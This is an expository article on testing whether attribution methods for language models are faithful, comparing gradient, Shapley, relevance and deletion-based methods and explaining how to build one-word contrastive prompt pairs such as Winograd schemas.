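# Testing the faithfulness of attribution methods with contrastive prompt pairs

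## What an attribution method claims, and what would make the claim false

An attribution method gives each word of a prompt, or each internal part of a language model, a score for how much it contributed to the model's output. Software usually displays the scores as a heat-map over the prompt, with stronger colour on higher-scoring words. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on the subject, lists uses for such a map, including finding out why a model produced a particular word and whether it relied on demographic details when it should not have.

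A heat-map of attribution scores can look sensible and still misdescribe the model. One way to check is to change a single word of the prompt, measure how much the output changes, and compare that change with the scores. A contrastive prompt pair is two prompts that are identical except for one word, chosen because it should change the output. In an example from the course notes, if an attribution puts a high score on "France" in "The capital of France is", then replacing "France" with "Italy" should change the answer from "Paris" to "Rome".

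### Tokens, logits and the logit difference

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. It then uses the final layer's output to compute a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token.

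A single logit is awkward to explain because much of what raises the logit of "Paris" also raises that of "Rome", since both are capital cities and both fit the grammar. The logit difference, the logit of one answer token minus that of a rival, cancels these shared effects. It also translates directly into odds. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a difference of 1 corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favour of the first token, and a difference of 3 to about 20 to 1. The paper excludes cases where the difference is 1 or less, partly because a change in numerical precision alone can move logits by up to about 0.5.

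### What the methods compute

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution as a list of numbers, one for each part of the input, where each number is that part's contribution to the prediction relative to a reference input. An attribution method is then a function:

A(model, input, output) = (a₁, …, aₙ)

A score for "France" therefore applies only to one model, one prompt and one output. The same is true when the method scores the model's internal parts instead of words. In the formulas below, f is the output under study, such as the logit difference, and xᵢ is the embedding of token i.

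Attention weights are the scores that take the least computation to obtain. A layer uses attention to move information between positions in the text, and *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes Pᵢⱼ for the weight that position i gives to position j. The layer multiplies each weight by a list of values and adds up the results, so a large weight has no effect if the values it multiplies make no difference downstream. Later layers also mix information from different positions again. For both reasons, a raw weight is a poor guide to how a word affected the final output.

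Gradient × input starts from the slope of the output instead. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, give it as

aᵢ = ∇ᵢf(x) · xᵢ

where ∇ᵢf(x) describes how f responds to a tiny change in the embedding of token i. Trouble comes when the function has gone flat. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 afterwards. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the score is zero, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

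Their own method, Integrated Gradients, averages the slope along the straight line from a reference input x′ to the real input:

aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the slope is 1 for half of the line and 0 for the other half. The average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so the score is their product, 1, which is the whole change. In general, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

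SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows the Shapley value from game theory. Imagine the words joining the prompt one at a time in random order. A word's score is the average change in the output at the moment it joins:

aᵢ = Σ_S |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

Here S runs over all sets of the other words, |S| is the size of the set, and v(S) is the output when only the words in S are present. The number of sets doubles with every added word, so in practice software samples them. The user also has to choose how to represent an absent word in the model's input.

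Leave-one-out needs the same decision but far fewer runs. It removes or blanks one token at a time and records the drop, aᵢ = f(x) − f(x without i).

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the output. It divides the output score among the units that fed into it, then divides each unit's share among that unit's inputs, and so on down to the tokens. Each step follows the rule Rⱼ = Σᵢ Rᵢ←ⱼ, where Rⱼ is unit j's share and Rᵢ←ⱼ is the part of it passed to input i, so strict versions neither create nor lose relevance. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) notes that gradient × input, which belongs to a different family of methods, is equivalent to one form of LRP when the reference and all the network's bias terms are zero.

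DeltaTrace, from October 2026, also passes backwards through the network, but it compares two complete runs. One uses the original prompt, and the other masks the words under study. At each operation, DeltaTrace replaces the slope at a point with the slope between the two runs. The resulting scores add up to the measured change in the log-probability of the response, and the sign of each score shows whether the word supported or opposed the response.

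Two of these methods can disagree without either being wrong. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) consider the function f = x₁ × x₂ at the point (1, 1). With the reference (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each variable ½. With the reference (1, 0), it gives the first variable 0 and the second 1, because only the second differs from the reference. Sundararajan and colleagues show that methods can disagree even when they share a reference. For f = min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with the reference (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first variable, while the Shapley value splits it evenly. A score is therefore a claim about a particular comparison, and a fair test must specify which comparison it uses to judge the method.

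### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities that earlier work often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because the judge will act on it.

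Jacovi and Goldberg also describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, since a nicer-looking explanation would signal a correct answer, but the highlighted words would have nothing to do with how the model worked. They conclude that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. It should not involve human-provided correct answers either, because explanations of wrong predictions should be as open to testing as explanations of right ones. Consistent with this, *ICE* (2026) found practically no correlation (below 0.04 in absolute value) between agreement with people and measured faithfulness in GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral models on e-SNLI, a set of sentence pairs with human explanations.

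Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation is simpler than the computation it describes, so it loses information and must misdescribe the computation for some inputs. Anyone who looks hard enough will therefore find a counterexample to any method. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended use.

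One failed pair refutes the claim that a method is faithful everywhere, but on Jacovi and Goldberg's account that claim was already false. It is more useful to know how often the method fails, by how much, and on what sort of sentence. But if faithfulness is a matter of degree, a defender can dismiss any bad result by saying that the method is still somewhat faithful. A graded claim can be tested only if the tester decides in advance how large an error counts and how many errors are too many. Jacovi and Goldberg left the formal criteria as a challenge to the field.

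### Agreement and validity

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, offer a definition that includes such a threshold. They call an attribution faithful with respect to a model, a family of interventions (such as replacing a token) and a tolerance ξ if it meets two conditions. The first is agreement: the scores must predict what happens when someone carries out the intervention. If Δℓ is the observed change in the logit and Δ̂ℓ is the change that the scores alone imply, then

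|Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ

Suppose the scores imply that a swap will lower a logit by 8, but it falls by 10.5. The error is 2.5, so the attribution passes with a tolerance of 3 and fails with a tolerance of 1.

The second condition, validity, is that the interventions must produce inputs of a kind that the model's training covered. Otherwise the measured change may reflect the model's response to strange text more than the role of the word. Deletion tests, which remove the highest-scored words, often have this problem.

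Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, which built a model called Steerling-8B to meet these conditions. Its training masks tokens, so masked words are among the inputs it was trained on. They argue that methods applied after ordinary training don't guarantee that the conditions are met. Gradients describe the effects of tiny changes, when people want to know about large ones, and SHAP and leave-one-out often rely on blanks or zero vectors that were absent from the model's training. The definition therefore favours Guide Labs' own product, which matters when Madsen and colleagues use it to criticise other methods. The two conditions are still useful without Steerling-8B. Swapping one word so that the sentence stays natural comes much closer to validity than inserting a blank, and it requires no retraining.

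### Why the claim needs a prediction

As it stands, evidence can't overturn the claim that the word "France" drove the answer. If the answer stays "Paris" after we swap "France" for another word, a defender can reply that other words then produced the answer, or that "drove" only meant "contributed".

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, show how to make an unfalsifiable claim testable. They start with the claim that neurons which respond to specific features are the "foundation" of a network's function, and object that it doesn't specify what would make it false. A second version predicts that such neurons exist, which is testable but shows little, since they might exist without mattering. A third predicts that disabling them will lower accuracy. The strongest version predicts that accuracy will fall on inputs containing the feature, in proportion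 to how selective the disabled neurons are. They pair this version with a rival hypothesis that makes its own prediction.

The claim about "France" can be strengthened in the same stages. It starts as a description of the heat-map, in which "France" has a high score. It becomes a prediction about the model when we add that replacing "France" with "Italy" will lower the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome". We can make the prediction stronger by adding that the fall will match the scores within a stated tolerance, and that swapping a low-scoring word will have a smaller effect. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly asks that claims about a model's internal features come with predictable effects of interventions and clear criteria for success or failure.

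A stated prediction can still be too easy to satisfy. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) describes the relevant test well: if the supposed mechanism were absent, how likely is the method to reveal its absence? The France pair is a weak test because a crude procedure that highlights every proper noun would pass it. Pairs that differ in an inconspicuous word, such as the adjective in a sentence about a trophy that does not fit in a suitcase, are harder to pass by luck.

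Sundararajan and colleagues found that every empirical test they could think of mixed up errors from the altered data, the model and the attribution method, so they turned to mathematical axioms. A prompt pair helps separate the model's errors from the attribution method's, because the tester measures the model's behaviour without using the attribution. If a poor model answers "Paris" to both prompts with the same confidence, the measured effect is close to zero. An attribution that implies a large effect is then wrong about that model, even if it would be right about a better one. Altered data can still cause errors, which is why the validity condition is needed.

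### Two meanings of "contrastive"

The literature uses "contrastive" for two different comparisons. Drawing on earlier philosophy, Miller (2018) distinguishes "Why P rather than Q?" from "Why P but Q?" in *Contrastive Explanation*. "Why did the program label this picture a crow rather than a magpie?" compares the output for one picture with an output that did not occur. "Why did it label this picture a crow but that one a magpie?" compares the actual outputs for two pictures.

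Yin and Neubig explain why a model predicts one token rather than another for a single input. Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking". Ordinary attribution tends to put the highest score on the word just before the prediction, which explains little beyond the "-ing" form. Yin and Neubig apply gradient × input and similar methods to the difference between the model's scores for the two tokens. Comparing "barking" with "crying" highlights "dog", and comparing it with "walking" highlights "stop". Tan and colleagues also use "contrastive attribution" in this sense. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) instead compares two inputs. It subtracts a model's internal state for "cold dog" from its state for "hot dog" and finds food words such as "crispy" in the difference.

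A contrastive prompt pair compares two inputs, while the logit difference compares two output tokens. The test uses both. Write D for the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The measured effect of the changed word is

D("The capital of France is") − D("The capital of Italy is")

If D is 6 for the first prompt and −5 for the second, the measured effect is the difference, 11. An attribution of D on the France prompt alone is "contrastive" in Yin and Neubig's sense, but nobody has yet checked it against a second prompt.

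### The test in four steps

1. Choose the pair: two natural prompts that differ in one word, and two answer tokens whose order the change should affect.
2. Measure the effect by running the model on both prompts and subtracting one logit difference from the other.
3. Compute the attribution for the same logit difference, and record the reference input if the method uses one.
4. Compare the scores with the measured effect, using a prediction and a tolerance fixed before the run.

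## Why deletion, agreement and good looks are weak tests

Researchers also check attributions without prompt pairs, by deleting the highlighted words, comparing a method's scores with those of other methods or with human judgement, or scrambling the model to see whether the heat-map changes. These checks are easy to run, and some catch real failures. But an unfaithful method can do well on any of them, and a faithful one can sometimes do badly.

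### Deletion tests

A deletion test starts from the idea that a model should become less sure of its answer when it loses the words it relied on. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned this idea into two scores. ERASER is a collection of seven datasets, including film reviews and questions about Wikipedia passages, in which people have marked the text that supports the correct answer. Let m(x) be the probability that a model gives to its predicted class for the text x, and let r be the words that an attribution highlights. Then

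comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means removing the highlighted words hurt the prediction. Low sufficiency is good because it means those words were almost enough by themselves. If a model rates a review as positive with probability 0.78, and with probability 0.72 when given only the highlighted words, sufficiency is 0.06. For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues highlight the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% and average the results. Comprehensiveness cannot exceed m(x), so its maximum varies from model to model.

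Both scores depend on how the model responds to text with words missing. Suppose removing half of a sentence lowers a model's confidence by 0.3, whichever half is removed. Every attribution, including one that highlights words at random, then gets a comprehensiveness of about 0.3 at that setting.

The usual complaint about deletion tests, known as the validity problem, is that confidence may fall only because removing words made the text strange. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) consider this complaint too weak, because removing the words clearly did change the prediction of the particular trained model being tested. They object instead that a model's response to broken text depends largely on accidents such as its random starting weights. They imagine training BERT, an early language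 model often used for classification, to judge the sentiment of single words. To measure a word's importance, the tester replaces it with a special mask token, so every score involves the model's output for the mask alone. The training data never contained that input, so those accidents largely determine the output and thereby affect every importance score.

To test how much deletion scores depend on a model's training, Hase and colleagues trained a second set of BERT models on ordinary texts plus copies with most of the words removed. This lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets, but it changed the deletion scores considerably. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the best word sets found by random search had a comprehensiveness of 56 points for the ordinary models and 32 for the second set. The ranking of methods also changed. On SNLI, a set of sentence pairs,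 a gradient-based search for the best words did 26 points better than Integrated Gradients on sufficiency with the ordinary models, but one point worse with the second set. Some change is legitimate because the models are different, but a 26-point lead that disappears after training on incomplete texts is poor evidence about how the models process whole sentences.

A researcher can even raise the scores without changing the explanations. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, trained a detector to recognise whether a text is an original, a set of highlighted words, or the remainder without those words. Their program runs the ordinary model on originals, but outputs full confidence in the predicted class for highlighted words alone and zero for the remainder. Predictions and explanations for real film reviews stayed the same, but the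 comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations rose from 0.18 to 0.89, and that of random highlighting rose from 0.01 to 0.65. The best unmodified method, LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for many altered copies of a text, scored only 0.38.

Ordinary models presumably don't contain such a detector, but the experiment shows that two models can behave identically on every real review and still get very different deletion scores. A deletion score depends on how a model handles fragments as well as how it handles real text.

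Training on fragments doesn't prevent every way of gaming the scores either. EVAL-X, another set of scores, uses a separate evaluator model whose training included masked text. Hsia and colleagues obtained the best possible EVAL-X scores with explanations that only encode the predicted label. They illustrate this with a program that outputs a full stop for a positive prediction and a comma for a negative one.

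### Random word sets as a comparison

An obvious improvement is to check whether the highlighted words do better than random ones. DeYoung and colleagues published ERASER scores for random word orders, averaged over ten runs, so *ICE* is not quite fair when it criticises ERASER for having no random baseline. Some of the real methods did worse than random. On e-SNLI, for example, attention had a sufficiency of 0.58 against 0.49 for random orders, where lower is better. However, ERASER lacks a statistical test of whether such differences exceed chance.

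ICE adds one. For each text, it keeps the 20% of tokens with the highest attribution scores, gets rid of the rest, and measures how much of the prediction survives:

retention = (s(kept tokens) − s(empty input)) / (s(full text) − s(empty input))

Here s is the model's score for its original prediction. In the paper's example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78. The score is 0.72 with only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left and 0.50 with an empty input, so retention is 0.22 / 0.28, or 79%. ICE then repeats the measurement with 50 random token sets of the same size. If the attribution beats 46 of them, its win rate is 92%, compared with about 50% by chance. Because the random sets also leave broken text, a general loss of confidence largely cancels out in the comparison.

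ICE either deletes tokens or replaces them with stretches of text from other examples in the dataset, after filtering out words that would give away the label. The experiments cover seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters: GPT-2, LFM2, Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5, Mistral and DeepSeek. The English tasks use 500 examples each of short film-review snippets (SST-2), full film reviews (IMDB), sentence pairs (e-SNLI) and news topics (AG News). The experiments also include sentiment tasks in French, German, Hindi, Chinese, Turkish and Arabic. The attributions come from attention weights and gradients.

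The choice between deletion and replacement sometimes decides the verdict:

| Model and task | Attribution | Win rate, deletion | Win rate, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.2, IMDB | attention | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI | attention | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Mistral, AG News | attention | 51.7% | 42.7% |

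The top row has the largest gap, 44 percentage points. Someone who used only deletion would conclude that attention explains Llama 3.2's answers on e-SNLI slightly better than gradients do. With replacement, gradients lead by about 41 points. Gaps this large are unusual, as the median gap for attention was 1.7 points across the 21 combinations of model and short-text task. On the long reviews, replacement usually gave the higher win rate, and ICE suggests this is because deleting most of a long review leaves badly damaged input.

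Replacing words isn't always a better test than deleting them. In the paper's illustration, the filler around "gorgeous" and "seductive" includes "slow" and "familiar", and the win rate drops from 92% to 44%. The model may be responding to the new words as well as to the loss of the old ones. ICE recommends reporting both figures and treating any gap between them as uncertainty about the attribution.

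In 18 of the 56 English deletion results, the attributions had a win rate below 50% against random words, and 14 of those 18 came from gradients. Sixteen of the 18 had win rates between 40% and 50%, so they were about as good as random. The two that were clearly worse were gradients for GPT-2 on e-SNLI, at 29.5%, and for DeepSeek on news topics, at 39.1%. In one example, for the phrase "gorgeous, witty, seductive", the gradient method picked out the word "a" in Llama 3.1's input and lost to every random set.

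Even the clear failures need to be interpreted carefully, because small choices change the results. On e-SNLI, gradients for GPT-2 had win rates of 14.7%, 24.0% and 68.6% under three wordings of the instructions. In French, GPT-2's attention had a win rate of 15.8% in the main results, but 49.0% at the same 20% setting in an appendix that varies the number of kept tokens.

Beating random words is also an easy test. A program that highlights every adjective would probably pass it on film reviews without using the model at all.

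### Agreement with other methods and with people

Popular attribution methods often highlight different words, but even when they agree, this is weak evidence that they are faithful, because many of them share parts of their calculation. Gradient × input multiplies a slope by the input, and Integrated Gradients multiplies a slope by the input's distance from a reference. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) shows the effect of this on pictures of handwritten digits. The background pixels are zero, so with a black reference image both methods give the background a score of zero for any model. Both heat-maps then trace the digit, and they agree because both reproduce the input image. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input can also agree with one another while disagreeing with the results of interventions on the model.

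Disagreement between attribution methods is as weak a test of faithfulness as agreement, because two methods can differ without either being wrong, and a method whose ranking differs from all the others may be the only faithful one.

A more basic problem with comparing scores with human judgement is that it measures plausibility, as DeYoung and colleagues acknowledge. If a sentiment classifier has learned to count exclamation marks, a faithful attribution would give them the highest scores. Human annotators would mark words such as "wonderful", so the faithful attribution would get a low agreement score. An unfaithful one that highlighted "wonderful" would get a high score, even though it would hide the fault in the classifier.

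One dataset in ERASER shows that attribution scores can match expert judgement well with no sign that the model used the highlighted words. The task is to decide whether a medical article reports that a treatment worked, and doctors marked the relevant passages. Attention scores matched the doctors' markings far better than random scores did (0.51 against 0.01, on a scale that ends at 1). Yet removing the words that attention ranked highest had no more effect on the model's confidence than removing random words (comprehensiveness scores of −0.002 and −0.001). This doesn't prove that attention was unfaithful here, because the model was poor at the task and comprehensiveness has the faults described above.

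### Heat-maps of random networks

A heat-map that explains what a model has learned should change if that learning is destroyed. Adebayo and colleagues used this idea to design two checks, which they ran on image classifiers. In the first, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the heat-maps before and after. In the second, they trained a new model on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised them, then compared its heat-maps with those of a model trained on the correct labels.

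Plain gradients passed, because their heat-maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during backpropagation, failed. Its heat-maps looked the same however much of the network was random. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines in a picture without a trained model. Integrated Gradients and gradient × input gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had become random, but the signs of the scores were scrambled almost at once, a change that a person looking at the picture would have missed.

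This was an important warning about judging heat-maps by eye. As a way of ranking methods, though, the check has drawn serious criticism.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the check's results depend on the choice of pictures. When a picture contains a single centred object, even a random network may respond mostly to that object, so its heat-map can legitimately match the trained network's. They made a new task by placing two pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only one determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained model and both pictures for the random one, so it passed, as did plain gradients. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the check, even when run carefully, may be too weak to separate one method from another.

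Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the check can favour the wrong methods. The similarity measure includes the covariance between the two heat-maps, which is about zero for random noise, so a method that outputs pure noise gets close to the best possible result. A noisy method can therefore look sensitive to the model when it is only unstable.

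A faithful method may have to score badly on a test that randomises layers and expects the heat-map to change. Write the network as g(φ(x)), where φ stands for the lower layers and g for the upper ones. If φ doesn't respond to some part of the input, g can't respond to it either, whether g is trained or random. A faithful attribution should give that part a score near zero both times, which makes the two heat-maps similar. Networks with skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged, show the same effect more directly. In ResNet-34, an image classifier with skip connections, the logits before and after randomising a layer remained clearly correlated. The output had changed only partly, so its explanation should have changed only partly too.

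Binder and colleagues compared the results of the randomisation check with those of a test that covers parts of the picture with blurred patches. Guided Backpropagation and several forms of LRP did poorly on the randomisation check but clearly beat plain gradients, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients on the patch test. At least one of the two tests must therefore be a bad guide to faithfulness. The patch test can't be used to decide which ranking is right, because it is related to the deletion test and has some of the same weaknesses.

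More recent discussion has moved from images to language models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to respond. They had made many comparisons without correcting for the number. The 2025 paper does the same with a BERT model that has random weights. Using 300 sentences from film reviews and no correction, it finds internal values that correlate with sentiment at the usual 5% threshold.

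That case is easy to fix, but the paper's next one, which involves probes, is harder. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as sentiment, from a model's internal values. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from 100 copies of the network with random weights. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. Much of this information is present in the input tokens and remains after passing through random layers, so a successful probe doesn't show that training put it there.

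These experiments concern probes. For attribution methods the paper relies on Adebayo and colleagues and other earlier work. Its proposed remedy does carry over. The tester picks a statistic T that measures how good an explanation is, computes it for the trained model and for B random networks, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks with T at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. For attributions, the paper suggests using the correlation between the scores and the actual effects of interventions as T. This is better than visual similarity because some words affect an untrained network's output more than others, so a tidy heat-map of that network could be accurate. Checking its accuracy requires changing the words and measuring the effect on the output.

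### What a one-word swap adds, and what it gives up

Swapping one word avoids several of these problems. Both prompts in a pair are natural text, so a detector like the one Hsia and colleagues built would have nothing to detect. The tester also knows exactly what changed. When a test replaces 80% of a review, nobody can tell which of the removed or inserted words moved the prediction.

With a swap, we can also predict which answer the model will shift toward, whereas with a deletion we can predict only that confidence will fall, which can happen for many reasons. An input that merely disrupted the model might remove its preference for "Paris", but we would have no particular reason to expect a preference for "Rome".

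However, each contrastive pair tests only the score on the word it swaps. The France pair, for example, doesn't test the score on "capital", and some words, such as "of", have no natural substitute. The swap also compares France with Italy rather than with no country at all, so it doesn't measure any effect that the two names share.

Swapping a single word can also mislead when several words have a similar effect on the prediction. In "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", replacing "gorgeous" with "recent" may barely change the prediction, because two other words of praise remain. A tester could wrongly conclude that the model ignored "gorgeous". A deletion test can remove all three adjectives and reveal their joint effect, which a single swap can't do.

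Deletion tests also run automatically on any text, so ICE could cover 500 examples per dataset in seven models. A prompt pair needs a word with a natural replacement and two answers whose ranking the replacement should reverse. These are easy to find in short factual sentences, but usually not in a 700-word film review.

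## Building a pair and confirming that the word matters

The sentence about a trophy that doesn't fit in a suitcase makes a harder test than the France pair, because the answer depends on an adjective. Written as two prompts, it reads:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big. The word "it" refers to the
- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small. The word "it" refers to the

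With "big", the next word should be "trophy". With "small", it should be "suitcase". The output to measure is

D = logit(trophy) − logit(suitcase)

and the measured effect is D for the "big" prompt minus D for the "small" prompt. If a model has a D of 3 with "big" and −2 with "small", the measured effect is 5.

Another model might have a D of 4 with "big" and 1 with "small". It answers "trophy" both times, so one answer is wrong, but the adjective still changes D by 3. The average, 2.5, is a general preference for "trophy" that may come from the order of the nouns or anything else the prompts share. An attribution test can use this model too, because the test only requires that the adjective affect the output, whether or not the answers are right.

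### Winograd schemas

The trophy pair is a Winograd schema, named after Terry Winograd. His 1972 thesis contains a sentence in which city councilmen refused demonstrators a permit because they "feared" violence or, in the other version, "advocated" it. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, recount how Hector Levesque later proposed such pairs as a test of common sense for AI. The trophy sentence was the first of his eighteen examples. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) calls "small" the special word in this sentence and "large" its alternate. Swapping them changes which noun "it" refers to.

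Levesque wanted pairs because they rule out shortcuts. Kocijan and colleagues note that any clue other than the special word favors the same noun in both sentences, so it must be wrong in one of them. For example, a program that always picks the nearer noun gets exactly one of the two right. Pairs also help with attribution, because clues that the two prompts share can't by themselves explain a difference in D, so the difference must involve the changed word.

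Some of Levesque's other conditions matter less for attribution tests. He excluded "The women stopped taking the pills because they were [pregnant/carcinogenic]", because pills can't be pregnant and a program could solve it without much common sense. An attribution test could still use that pair, since a faithful method should give "carcinogenic" a high score even if the model relies on a simple association with the word. There is more reason to be cautious about a sentence in which a racecar zooms past a school bus because it was going so "fast" or "slow". Racecars and speed go together in ordinary text, so the model may favour one answer whichever adjective follows. *Winograd Schemas and Machine Translation* (2016) notes that trophies and suitcases are not associated with "large" or "small" in this way.

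### Rules for writing a pair

A pair should change only one possible cause of the model's output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, show that different edits test different parts of what the model does. Starting from "The Colosseum is in", a tester can change the landmark to the Louvre, translate the prompt into Italian, or ask for the country instead of the city. If a prompt combined two of these edits, the tester couldn't tell which one changed the output. The rest of the prompt also shouldn't repeat the clue. In "The big trophy doesn't fit in the small suitcase because it is too big", changing the last adjective leaves the earlier ones in place, and they may keep the answer at "trophy".

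Both prompts should have the same number of tokens. Zhang and Nanda (2023) follow this rule in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* when they replace one landmark or name with another. An extra token shifts every later word by one position, which introduces a second change to the input and prevents the tester from matching the two prompts' scores or internal values position by position. Models split words differently, so a pair with equal token counts in one model may have unequal counts in another. The two answers should preferably be single tokens as well, because otherwise the logit difference compares only their first tokens.

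Both prompts in a pair should be natural text. Zhang and Nanda compared replacing the important words with adding random noise to their embeddings. They used each method in activation patching, which copies an internal value from one prompt's run into another's. When they looked for the layers of GPT-2 XL that recall facts, the peak effect was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. In a smaller GPT-2, noise made one component appear to harm a task that, according to earlier evidence, it helps. The component's usual behaviour had largely disappeared under the noise. They offer this as tentative evidence that noise breaks the model's normal mechanisms.

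Natural pairs take time to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the published Winograd schemas, managed about three an hour. A small addition can ruin a pair. For example, if the sentence first mentions that the trophy is an awkward shape, readers no longer take "it" in "it is too small" to mean the suitcase. It is easier to make pairs by swapping a sentiment word in an SST-2 film review.

The tester should also write down the expected direction before running the model. Here, D should be higher with "big" than with "small". Almost any edit moves D a little, so a change in D is weak evidence that the model responded to the meaning of the word. If each direction were equally likely, D would move in the expected direction for all of ten independent pairs only about once in a thousand attempts.

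The logit difference can mislead even when it changes in the right direction. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that it may change because one answer became more likely or because the other became less likely. An intervention that damages the model tends to even out its predictions, which alone shrinks the gap between the answers, so it helps to check the log-probability of each answer separately. With the trophy pair, the change to "small" should raise the log-probability of "suitcase" as well as lower that of "trophy".

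Finally, each swap should be tested in both directions. An attribution method scores each prompt separately, so it might give "big" a suitable score in one prompt but give "small" too low a score in the other. Reversing the swap changes only the sign of the measured effect.

In activation patching, the two directions can give different results for the same component. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component C that switches on if either A or B is on. In their example, A and B are both on in the "big" run and off in the "small" run. Copying either value alone from the "big" run into the "small" run switches C on. Copying either value alone in the opposite direction has no effect on C, because the other component keeps it on. A tester who tried only that direction would conclude that neither A nor B matters. If C needed both A and B, copying from "big" into "small" would be the misleading direction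 instead.

### Swapping, deleting and inserting

Deleting "big" from the trophy prompt leaves "because it is too", followed by a full stop. This makes the prompt one token shorter and removes any reason to prefer "suitcase". As in the deletion tests described earlier, the model may be responding partly to the broken sentence. Deletion is still useful for words that have no natural replacement.

Insertion works well when the cause is an addition, such as a hint or a hedging word like "maybe". The original prompt has no attribution score for the inserted word, so the tester can check the attribution only on the longer prompt. Insertion also shifts the later tokens, as deletion does.

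A swap avoids these problems but measures the effect of "big" only relative to "small". Replacing "big" with "heavy" would give a different effect, so the tester should report the replacement along with the result.

### What should matter and what does

A well-written pair shows which word a competent reader would use. The model may use something else.

Yin and Neubig tested attributions on sentences where grammar determines the important word. They took the sentences from BLiMP, a collection of English sentence pairs in which a small change makes one sentence ungrammatical. For example, "Many teenagers were helping themselves" is correct, but replacing "themselves" with "herself" makes it wrong. The pronoun must agree with "teenagers", so Yin and Neubig treated "teenagers" as known evidence and checked whether attribution methods ranked it highly. They tested 12 sets of 1,000 pairs, covering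 five kinds of grammatical rule.

One measure averages the reciprocal rank of the highest-ranked evidence word across the sentences, so a method that always ranked an evidence word first would score 1. In GPT-2, gradient × input scored 0.58 when applied to the correct word alone, no better than random scores, and 0.64 when applied to the difference between the two candidate words. In GPT-Neo, a similar model, blanking out one word at a time scored 0.64 for the correct word alone and 0.71 for the difference, compared with 0.59 for random scores.

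These results show how well the attributions match the grammar, but they show faithfulness only if the model also follows the grammar in the expected way. In the example, "Many" and "were" are plural too. If a model chose "themselves" because of "were", a faithful attribution would rank "were" first and score lower on alignment. When GPT-2 preferred the correct word, explaining the difference gave better alignment for every method and measure, but there was no clear pattern when it preferred the wrong word. We might expect this if the model failed to use the evidence properly in those sentences, in which case a low attribution score for "teenagers" could be accurate.

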